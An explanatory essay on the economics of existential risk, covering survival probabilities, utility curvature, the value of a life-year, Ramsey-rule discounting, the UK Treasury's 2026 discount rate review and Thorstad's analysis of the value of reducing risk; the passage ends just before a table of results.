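# The economics of existential risk, growth and patient philanthropy

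## Survival, growth and the value of life: the parts the models share

The economics of existential risk applies growth theory and cost-benefit analysis to events that could end human history. Economists in this field define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The man-made risks they usually consider are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They use models to study how much weight a government should give to a future that may never happen, whether getting richer makes extinction more or less likely, how AI could affect growth, and whether a donor who cares about the far future should give now or invest. The models reach quite different conclusions, but they treat survival, consumption, the value of a year of life and economic growth in much the same way.

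Much of the work comes from a small circle around the Global Priorities Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Gustav Alexandrie was on its staff, and Maya Eden, Philip Trammell and Charles Jones were research affiliates. Alexandrie and Eden have studied whether reducing extinction risk is unusually cost-effective. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford's business school, has weighed the gains from AI against the risk of extinction. Anton Korinek and Trammell wrote a survey on growth under transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all work or that breaks the long-run pattern of steady growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2020, mentored by Trammell, and they later rewrote it together. Trammell is now at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab,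 which posted a revision by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025).

### From a yearly hazard to the chance of survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Let S(t) be the probability that civilisation survives to time t, starting from S(0) = 1. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of catastrophe takes away a fraction δ(t)dt of whatever survival probability remains:

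dS/dt = −δ(t) × S(t)

Dividing both sides by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate δ(t). Adding up those falls from the start to time t, and undoing the logarithm, gives

S(t) = e^(−X(t)), where X(t) is the hazard rate added up from 0 to t.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this formula, and they call the sum over all future time cumulative risk.

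The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change made familiar a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day. At that rate, X over a century is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in later years even if the catastrophe has already happened. The error grows with the risk. At 1% a year, multiplication gives a 100% chance of catastrophe within a century, while the formula gives 63%.

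Cumulative risk is therefore not a probability, and it can exceed 1. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of AI development, one scenario has a cumulative risk of log 4, about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving the hazard at every date would lower that chance to 50%, rather than halving it to 37.5%.

Even a small constant hazard is fatal over long periods. At 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. It can survive indefinitely only if cumulative risk is finite, so the hazard has to fall towards zero fast enough. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, cumulative risk is 0.144 and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 87%. If, from the same starting point, the first halving takes a century and each later one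 takes twice as long as the one before, the hazard falls roughly like 1/t. It still approaches zero, but cumulative risk grows without limit. The chance of surviving is 79% after a thousand years and 40% after a million, and it continues to fall towards zero. For a hazard proportional to t^−κ, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for survival is that κ be greater than 1.

All this concerns man-made risk. Asteroids or supervolcanoes would eventually wipe out humanity, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. They leave natural risk out, so "survival" in their paper means surviving the dangers people create.

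### Why utility may have a ceiling

The next part is a rule for how much consumption is worth. Economists write the utility a person gets from consuming c in a year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Other authors write it as η, μ or θ. At consumption c, an extra unit is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption cuts its value to a half when γ is 1, to 35% when γ is 1.5, and to a quarter when γ is 2.

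Utility has a ceiling only if γ is above 1, in which case even infinite consumption would add only a finite amount of utility. If γ is 2, for example, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before. The gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. If γ is exactly 1, every doubling adds the same amount, so utility grows without limit, though slowly. If γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last.

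*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without a positive constant the formula would rank every life, however comfortable, below death. Adding the constant ū fixes this, and ū is also the upper limit on the utility anyone can get from a year of life.

Much therefore depends on whether γ is above or below 1, and economists have tried to estimate it from several kinds of behaviour. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reviewed the British evidence for the UK Treasury. One method assumes that income tax imposes the same loss of utility on everyone and infers γ from how steeply tax rates rise with income, which gives about 1.5. Another uses how readily households shift spending between years when interest rates change, and gives about 1.6. Demand for insurance gives 2.19, and surveys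 of life satisfaction give 1.32. Groom and Maddison (2019), in *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK*, pooled estimates of these kinds and got about 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. Outside Britain, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, used six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries and found values between 1.19 and 1.34.

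All of these methods have flaws. Governments set taxes with an eye to revenue, work incentives and votes as well as fairness. People buy insurance for reasons that have little to do with curvature, and it's hard to know whether two people who rate their lives 7 out of 10 are equally happy. Experts asked directly in a 2018 survey by Drupp and colleagues gave a mean of 1.35 but a median of 1. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25, up from the Treasury's existing value of 1. They gave tax schedules, well-being surveys and expert judgement more weight than private saving and insurance because they were setting a value for public decisions.

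Model-builders tend to use somewhat higher values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, as does *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation. *GATE* started from 2,735 estimates, collected by Havránek and colleagues, of people's willingness to shift consumption over time, which is the inverse of γ. The average for the United States was 0.594. This suggests a γ of about 1.7, but the conversion is approximate because the inverse of an average is not the average of the inverses. Jones uses 2 in his later work.

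The evidence leans towards a value above 1, but I don't think these data alone are enough to choose confidently between 1.25 and 1.5.

The ceiling also depends on assuming that γ stays constant at incomes many times higher than today's. Every estimate comes from people living within today's range of incomes, so nobody has data to check that assumption.

### What a year of life is worth

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life, and that amount is called the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of about this size or larger. The Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and uses $14.2 million for 2025, an increase that reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

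Jones converts the $10 million value of a life into a value per year. A typical 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000. Jones puts yearly consumption per person at around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

The figure of six is rough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts consumption at $56,000, which lowers the ratio to 4.5. Using the department's $14.2 million with that consumption figure raises it to 6.3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 4 and cite an estimate of about 5 for the United States in 2019. Dividing evenly by 40 years also ignores discounting. If people discount later years at 2%, a year now is worth about $366,000, or nine times the lower consumption figure.

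In the models, the ratio comes straight from the utility function:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the utility of being alive for a year rather than dead. Dividing by u′(c), the value of one more unit of consumption, converts that utility into units of consumption, and dividing by c expresses it as a multiple of a year's consumption. If every unit of consumption were worth the same, v would be 1. It is higher because the first units, which keep a person fed and housed, are worth far more than the last.

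The ratio also rises with income when γ is 1 or more. A richer person gets more utility from a year of life and loses less utility by giving up a given share of consumption. The table uses Jones's values of 1 for today's consumption and 6 for today's ratio, and the other values follow from his formula.

| γ | Ceiling on yearly utility (today = 6) | Life-year, consumption doubled | Life-year, consumption ten times higher |
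|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 9.3 | 23 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 25.5 | 650 |

The last two columns are in years of consumption at the new, higher level. With γ at 2, a person today already has six-sevenths of all the utility that consumption could provide. More consumption adds little utility, and staying alive to enjoy it becomes very valuable. This is why Jones's results about AI depend so strongly on γ.

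In these models, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life-year by γ + 1/v per cent, or about 2.2% when γ is 2 and v is 6. But a 2017 meta-analysis by Viscusi and Masterman found that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by closer to 0.6%. If that held as whole societies grew richer, the value of a life-year would fall relative to consumption, and richer societies would have less reason to give up a growing share of consumption for safety.

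To extend the value of a personal risk to extinction, Jones's models assume that a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of a random 10% of the population. The risk to each individual is the same, but Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse. Scaling up the value of a statistical life is also a problem, because it is a price for small risks. For a 1% risk, it gives $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head in the United States.

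### Where growth comes from

In a model with exogenous growth, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone in the model does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model is of this kind. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides only how much of that potential to give up for safety. In their simulation, potential consumption grows at 2% a year, roughly the rate at which the United States has grown for the past 150 years. At that rate, consumption doubles in 35 years and increases about sevenfold in a century.

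Endogenous growth models are meant to explain the growth rate. Researchers produce ideas, which raise output. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so one good discovery can make a whole economy more productive. In semi-endogenous growth, the version Jones favours, new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. A fixed number of researchers would therefore produce slower and slower growth, and keeping the rate steady requires ever more research effort. Jones reckons that raising growth from 2% to 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. AI that could do research might supply the extra effort.

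Treating growth as exogenous is simpler, and it suits questions such as how faster technological progress would affect risk. It cannot show what a speed-up would cost, or what happens if safety research runs into diminishing returns. Diminishing returns matter because, in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, catastrophe may be impossible to avert if returns to research diminish rapidly and risk rises steeply with the size of the economy.

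Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner puts survival, utility and growth together by adding up, over all future years,

e^(−ρt) × S(t) × u(c(t))

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare. In their paper it can include natural extinction risk as well as pure time preference, which is the practice of counting welfare for less only because it comes later. (It is separate from the discount rate on money, which also depends on growth and γ through a formula called the Ramsey rule.)

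This example ignores ρ and assumes 2% annual growth and an annual hazard of 0.1%. If γ is 2, a century of growth raises annual utility from 6 to 6.86, but the 9.5% chance that nobody is alive then lowers expected utility to 6.21. The risk cancels about three-quarters of the gain from growth. If γ is 1, utility rises to 7.98 and expected utility is 7.22, so the same risk cancels less than two-fifths of the gain.

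## Setting a discount rate when humanity might not survive

The planner in the last example added up utility, but a government department deciding whether to build a flood barrier measures costs and benefits in money. It needs a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future consumption relative to present consumption. It might mark down the barrier's later benefits because nobody may be alive to enjoy them, because the people it protects may be richer than people today, or because the government may care less about welfare that comes later.

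### Deriving the Ramsey rule

Economists combine these reasons in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published the theory behind it in 1928. Suppose a project gives one extra unit of consumption to people alive at time t. In the planner's sum, that unit adds

e^(−ρt) × S(t) × c(t)^(−γ)

The last factor is the value of an extra unit at consumption c(t), and ρ here covers pure time preference alone. The same unit today adds c(0)^(−γ). If the hazard rate is constant, S(t) is e^(−δt). If consumption grows at a constant rate g, then c(t) is c(0) × e^(gt). Dividing the future value by the present one leaves e^(−(ρ + δ + γg)t), so the discount rate on consumption is

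r = ρ + δ + γg

The hazard adds to the discount rate one for one, so doubling it from 0.1% to 0.2% a year raises r by 0.1 percentage points, whatever the values of the other terms. The constant ū, which represents how good it is to be alive at all, does not appear in r because the calculation concerns one more unit of consumption and holds the chance of survival fixed.

Menahem Yaari derived the same result for a single consumer in 1965. Someone who may die in any year, and who cares only about consumption while alive, discounts later years for the chance of death as well as for any impatience. Yaari's consumer can offset this by buying an annuity, which pays survivors a higher return because those who die forfeit their savings. Nobody can sell an annuity to humanity as a whole. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied the reasoning to the species in their 1979 textbook *Economic Theory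 and Exhaustible Resources*, where the possibility of extinction gives even a perfectly patient planner a reason to discount.

With no pure time preference, a hazard of 0.1%, γ at 1.5 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 3.1%. At that rate, £100 of consumption a century from now is worth £4.50 today. Without the hazard it would be worth £4.98, so nearly all of the discount comes from growth. If the project instead produces welfare directly, such as an extra year of healthy life, the growth term disappears because that year is no less valuable to a richer person, and r falls to ρ + δ. In this example, a year of healthy life a century from now has 90.5% of the weight of one today, and the whole reduction comes from the hazard.

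### Whether later welfare should count for less

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date at which a person lives cannot affect how much their happiness matters. Stern's climate review took the same view. Its 0.1% rate reflects only the chance of extinction, not impatience.

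Hilary Greaves, the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, reviewed the debate in *Discounting for public policy* (2017). The case for a zero rate rests on impartiality. If distance in space gives no reason to care less about someone's suffering, it's hard to see why distance in time should. Opponents mostly reply that impartiality would require too much of people alive now, or that governments and families have special duties to those close to them.

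William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose climate model conflicted with Stern's conclusions, made the first reply in a 2007 review. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year, forever, starting in about two centuries. With Stern's hazard and γ at 1, the loss adds up to 0.001 × e^(−0.2) ÷ 0.001, or 0.82 units of utility. Giving up 56% of one year's world consumption would lose the same amount, because log(0.44) is −0.82. Stern's assumptions would therefore justify sacrificing more than half of this year's consumption to prevent a 0.1% annual loss starting around 2200. If ρ is 1.5%, as in Nordhaus's own model, the acceptable sacrifice falls to about a third of 1%.

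Dasgupta made a similar point about saving. In a simple economy where investment always returns 4% and technology doesn't improve, the best saving rate is (r − ρ − δ)/(γr). Stern's values give 97.5%, which no society has come near. Raising γ to 2 while keeping ρ at zero lowers the rate to 49%, and technological progress lowers it further. The example therefore shows that ρ = 0 is hard to combine with γ = 1, but not that ρ = 0 is wrong.

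Nordhaus also thought that a government's discount rate should be consistent with the returns people earn and demand in markets. He used 1.5% for ρ, 2 for γ and growth of about 2%, which give a rate of 5.5%. Stern used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for γ and growth of 1.3%, which give 1.4%. At Stern's rate, £100 in a century is worth almost £25 now, and at Nordhaus's it is worth 41p. Differences in γ and growth account for a factor of 15 in this gap, and the 1.4-point difference in ρ accounts for the remaining factor of four, although people often describe the disagreement as one about impatience.

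Market returns reflect how people trade off consumption now against consumption later in their own lives, so they offer little guidance on the moral question of how much weight the living should give to people born three centuries from now.

One argument for pure time preference appeals to special duties. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that morality permits people to give extra weight to themselves and those near them, as parents do with their children. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting. Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute examined a version based on kinship in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), where δ is the rate of pure time preference. The present generation is more closely related to its children than to its remote descendants, so it might discount each successive generation a little more. Derek Parfit had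 objected that concern for kin should level off instead of shrinking towards nothing. Mogensen answered Parfit's objections and found other limits to the approach, but thought these largely disappear when the global community as a whole makes the decision.

Kinship is probably the best argument for a positive rate, but it doesn't naturally lead to a constant one. At 0.5% a year, people living 500 years from now count for 8% as much as people today, and people living 1,000 years from now count for 0.7%. Both groups are strangers to us, and kinship seems too weak a reason to value one twelve times as much as the other.

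With a zero discount rate, the welfare of an endless future could add up to infinity, which would leave the planner unable to compare policies. A constant, positive extinction risk of δ per year removes this problem if utility has a ceiling, because the expected length of the future is then 1/δ years. That is 1,000 years if δ is 0.1%, or 10,000 years if it is 0.01%.

### Putting a number on the hazard

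Stern's 0.1% was an assumption, and he acknowledged in his review that it looked high. A species facing that risk throughout its history would almost certainly not have lasted as long as ours. The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for 0.01% or less.

The length of human history limits how high the natural extinction risk could plausibly be, as Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued in 2019. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so the true risk is probably lower still. Applying the same 10% test to the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* gives the bound of one in 870,000. Only survivors can look back on a long history, which might bias the estimate, but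 the three researchers thought this effect unlikely to change the result much.

No such record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so economists have to rely on judgement for man-made risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. His estimates for individual sources were one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and about one in 10,000 for all natural causes together. One in six over a century corresponds to a constant hazard of −log(5/6)/100, or 0.18% a year.

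Groups of forecasters have mostly given lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 80 experts tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median expert gave 6%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. When they asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control within a century, the median answer was 5% and the mean was about 14%.

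| Estimate | Yearly hazard, if constant | Chance of surviving 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only (upper bound) | 0.0001% | over 99.9% |
| Ng (upper figure) | 0.01% | 95% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.013% | 94% |
| Median AI researcher (AI only) | 0.05% | 77% |
| Median tournament expert | 0.08% | 67% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 61% |
| Ord | 0.18% | 40% |

These figures measure somewhat different things. Ord includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, even if people survive, while the tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The AI researchers considered only one danger. Converting a century's forecast into a yearly rate also assumes that the danger is spread evenly and continues afterwards, though none of the forecasters said so.

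Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so there's no direct way to tell which group to believe. But the tournament also included shorter-term questions, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. This is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates of AI risk, to the extent that they depended on slow progress, but faster progress alone doesn't show how likely extinction is.

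The choice of hazard rate hardly matters for an ordinary public project. Over 30 years, an annual hazard of 0.01% removes 0.3% of a benefit's weight and Ord's figure removes about 5%. Over 500 years the difference is large, but a positive rate of pure time preference can still outweigh it. In a 2018 survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, the median answer for pure time preference was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, though the most common answer was zero. Even the median is nearly three times the highest hazard in the table.

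Confusing impatience with extinction risk can lead to double counting. An analyst who treats Stern's 0.1% as a measure of impatience and adds another 0.1% for extinction counts the same risk twice. An analyst who uses a discount rate that includes the hazard and then multiplies future benefits by the chance of survival makes the same mistake. At 0.1% a year, the correct weight for survival after a century is 0.905, and double counting lowers it to 0.819. This error is modest, but after 500 years the weight is 0.37 instead of 0.61.

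### The British government's rate

The UK government explicitly includes catastrophic risk in its discount rate. The rules are in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing public spending and regulation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement issued in February, set out how the rate was then calculated. Its notation differs from that used here, with δ for pure time preference, L for catastrophic risk and μ for the curvature of utility.

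| Component | Rate |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% |
| Catastrophic risk (L) | 1.0% |
| Curvature × growth | 1 × 2.0% = 2.0% |
| Social discount rate | 3.5% |

A 1% annual risk of extinction would be more than five times Ord's figure, but the Treasury did not intend its 1% as an extinction risk. Its guidance gave disruption from natural disasters as an example of what L covers, and included in L a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income. It also warned officials assessing foreign aid that catastrophic risk can differ considerably between countries, which cannot be true of the risk of human extinction.

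Yet the 1% affected decisions just as an extinction hazard would. HM Treasury told departments to discount effects on health and life at 1.5%. This rate left out the growth term but kept L, the 1% for catastrophic risk, so catastrophic risk made up two-thirds of the rate. For projects lasting more than 50 years, the guidance accepted Stern's ethical objection to pure time preference and required a second calculation that left out pure time preference but kept L. The discount rate in that calculation started at 3% and declined in steps to 0.86% after 300 years.

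In December 2025 the government appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the whole approach. It asked them, among other things, whether L still accounted correctly for catastrophic and systemic risk. Their June 2026 report kept L at 1% but proposed redefining it as a systematic risk premium, which lowers the value of projects whose benefits are greatest when society is already doing well. Freeman and Groom found that the existing term combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified proportions. They recommended leaving individual mortality out of the discount rate and allowing for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits.

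Freeman and Groom arrived at a 1% premium by weighing several estimates. The standard model linking risk to consumption gives a very low premium, or 0.3% to 0.5% if it allows for rare economic disasters. Financial market data imply about 1.9% for a typical public project, which the technical annexes calculate by multiplying an acceptable price of risk of 4.25% by 0.45, the estimated sensitivity of public projects to the wider market. Survey answers were close to 1%, and guidance in comparable countries mostly fell between 0% and 2%. The evidence supports a positive premium, but 1% is a compromise between methods whose estimates differ by a factor of about four.

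Disasters also enter the revised sum in a separate term, this time with a minus sign:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom compared this with survey answers, practice abroad and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, rounded it to 2%, then added the 1% premium to get 3%. The −0.5% allows for deep recessions and other severe shocks that leave people alive but poorer. A benefit that is certain to arrive is worth more if the future might be much poorer than expected, so the discount rate should fall.

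This is why it is a mistake to treat every disaster as extinction. If an event permanently halves everyone's consumption and γ is 1.25, an extra unit of consumption is worth 2^1.25, or 2.38, times as much to the survivors. A 1% yearly chance of such an event therefore lowers the discount rate on a safe benefit by 1% × 1.38, or about 1.4 percentage points, relative to steady growth without disasters. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by 1 point. In the forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction. Using the 9% as the extinction risk would make the hazard about nine times too high. It would also raise the discount rate to account for catastrophes that leave survivors, which make up most of the 9% and should lower the rate.

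Some projects, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, bring their benefits mainly in such disasters. For these, Freeman and Groom recommended a risk premium of −0.5%, which lowers the starting rate to 1.5%. Both schedules decline with time, and the difference between them becomes large, as the figures below show for £1 million of benefits arriving in 100 years.

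| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| Review, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Review, social insurance projects | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

The value of a standard project's distant benefits rises by about half, which brings it very close to the £77,400 from the Treasury's old calculation without pure time preference.

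In theory, every project should have its own premium, depending on how closely its benefits follow the economy. Eleven of the 12 experts who answered the question in the review's survey supported this, but only three of the 12 government respondents did. Norway allowed such adjustments from 1999 to 2014 and then stopped, partly because sectors applied them inconsistently. Freeman and Groom chose to make exceptions only where there was good evidence or a clear case of social insurance.

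Their formula has no separate term for human extinction. Adding one of 0.1% to a 3% rate would make little difference for a hospital or a railway, but it would matter more for projects with effects over several centuries. For anything beyond 125 years, though, Freeman and Groom recommended dropping the standard schedule and analysing the effects on welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound. For example, raising the rate from 2% to 2.5% removes 63% of the value of a benefit 200 years away.

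The Treasury was quick to adopt the review's headline rate. Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that it would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3%, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the change in the Budget on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The new rate equals the review's 2% plus its 1% risk premium, but we can't tell from the total alone whether the government has also accepted the new meaning of L, since a 1% allowance for catastrophe would give the same 3%.

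### Allowing for doubt about the hazard

Estimates of extinction risk differ so widely that a planner may not want to choose one. Averaging them and treating the average as a constant hazard badly understates the chance of a long future.

Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 1% a year or 0.01% a year. The average is 0.505%, and at that constant rate the chance of surviving 500 years is 8%. The correct method is to average the survival probabilities:

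S(500) = ½ × e^(−5) + ½ × e^(−0.05) = ½ × 0.007 + ½ × 0.951 = 0.479

Civilisation has a 48% chance of surviving 500 years, six times as high. A constant hazard that gave the same chance would be −log(0.479)/500, or about 0.15% a year. Repeating the calculation for other dates shows how this effective rate changes.

| Years from now | Chance of survival | Effective rate from today | Rate for the next year, given survival | Probability that the hazard is 1%, given survival |
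|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.505% | 0.505% | 50% |
| 100 | 68% | 0.39% | 0.28% | 27% |
| 500 | 48% | 0.15% | 0.017% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.08% | 0.010% | 0.005% |

The hazard in this example is constant. The discount rate falls because a civilisation that faced a risk of 1% a year would probably have ended early, so one that survives 500 years almost certainly faced the lower risk. The economist Martin Weitzman made the general argument in 1998 in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which dealt with uncertain interest rates. Economists have argued over whether to average present or future values in that case, but the dispute doesn't arise with an uncertain hazard, because the planner needs the overall probability of survival. The planner also remains consistent as the rate falls, because a survivor in year 500 who updates on having survived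 will use the same 0.017% that the planner assigned to that year at the start.

The official British discount rate declines with the time horizon for a related reason. Freeman and Groom used consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too brief to lower the rate much. Uncertainty about whether the economy will settle into a different long-run growth rate lowered it by 0.75 percentage points over a century. If growth is low, people in the future will be poorer and extra consumption will be worth more to them. The possibility of permanently low growth therefore increasingly determines the discount rate at longer horizons, much as the low hazard does here.

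Over very long periods, the result depends less on the exact hazards than on how much probability the planner gives to the low one. If the odds were nine to one in favour of the 1% hazard, the probability of surviving 500 years would be 10%. In the original example, the expected length of the future is 5,050 years, the average of 100 and 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the safer possibility. A constant hazard of 0.505%, the average of the two hazards, would give only 198 years. Anyone who gives some weight to Ng's estimate should therefore expect a much longer future than the average hazard implies, even if they think Ng is probably wrong.

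### When the project changes the hazard

The analysis so far has assumed that a project does not affect the risk of extinction. That is reasonable for a bridge, but it leaves out the main benefit of a programme to prevent engineered pandemics, since the programme is meant to raise the survival probability S(t).

Suppose a programme lowers the hazard from 0.1% to 0.09% a year for the next century and has no effect afterwards. It reduces cumulative risk by 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, which makes survival to any date after that century about 1% more likely. If utility stays at today's level and the planner has no pure time preference, the expected gain is about 9.5 years of utility for the whole population, 9 of them after the century ends. An appraisal that put 0.1% into the Ramsey rule and counted only consumption would miss this entire gain. The constant ū also matters again, because people who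 would otherwise not exist gain a whole life instead of one more unit of consumption. With pure time preference of 1% a year, the gain shrinks to 0.55 years.

The same distinction helps in judging a claim in a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. *The Paradox of Doom: Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It* concludes that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in avoiding it. Growiec and Prettner separate individual death from human extinction and consider people with different degrees of concern for their descendants. People can partly or fully make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction removes the children too. Extinction risk therefore always belongs in the discount rate, while individual mortality may not. This reasoning about the discount rate agrees with Dasgupta and Heal,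 and with Freeman and Groom's decision to exclude individual mortality.

Whether that follows depends on what the investment does. If utility and risk are constant, the future is worth 1/(ρ + δ) years of today's utility. The table shows how much different reductions in the hazard would add to that value if pure time preference is 1%.

| Initial hazard | Cut by 0.1 points | Halved | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
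| 0.1% | 9.1 years | 4.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 1% | 2.6 years | 16.7 years | 50 years |
| 5% | 0.3 years | 11.9 years | 83 years |

Cutting the hazard by a fixed amount is worth less when the hazard is higher, because whatever the cut saves will probably be lost to the remaining risk. This part of the paradox is true, and it could weaken the case for dealing with one danger when several others look unavoidable. But the value of eliminating the hazard rises with its size. The value of halving it rises until the hazard reaches about 1.4% a year, then falls. For a planner with no pure time preference, halving a higher hazard always adds fewer years, which is a better case for Growiec and Prettner than the one in the table. Someone who denies that there is any risk has no reason to pay for prevention, so acknowledging the risk cannot be what destroys the incentive.

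The conclusion is least convincing if the danger is temporary. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. If they are right, a higher risk today makes prevention more valuable. Removing a 10% risk over the next decade would save a tenth of everything that comes afterwards, and removing a 20% risk would save twice as much.

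## Judging whether a richer society buys enough safety

Preventing a catastrophe this century preserves a long future only if later centuries are fairly safe. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad, then at the Global Priorities Institute, extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out how much the value of prevention depends on this. Thorstad developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward*. Both papers dispute the common view that high estimates of existential risk make reducing it overwhelmingly important.

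### What one safer century is worth

Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected future is then worth

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r centuries

That is four centuries if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%. Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth 1/r centuries, which is this century plus everything expected afterwards. The gain is therefore

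f × r × 1/r = f centuries

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether r is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk gives the programme more to prevent but leaves less of a future to protect. Removing it entirely gains only one century.

A tenth of a century for eight billion people is 80 billion years of life, so the programme could still be an excellent use of money. But the gain is not astronomical, and a very small reduction in risk might not beat ordinary charity. By the same arithmetic, cutting the century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could do more good.

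Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable, but much less so when risk is high. If each century's value rises in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value rises with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With a 0.2% risk, these figures rise to 50 and almost 50,000, so reducing risk is worth far more if optimists about risk are right. Under the pessimist's assumptions, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in all centuries at once is worth only 0.56 of a century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists ignoring this background risk as a common error in estimating the value of prevention.

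The result changes if humanity is in a time of perils. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − s)/s

The first term, the gain during the dangerous period, is always less than f. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a 10% cut in a 20% risk.

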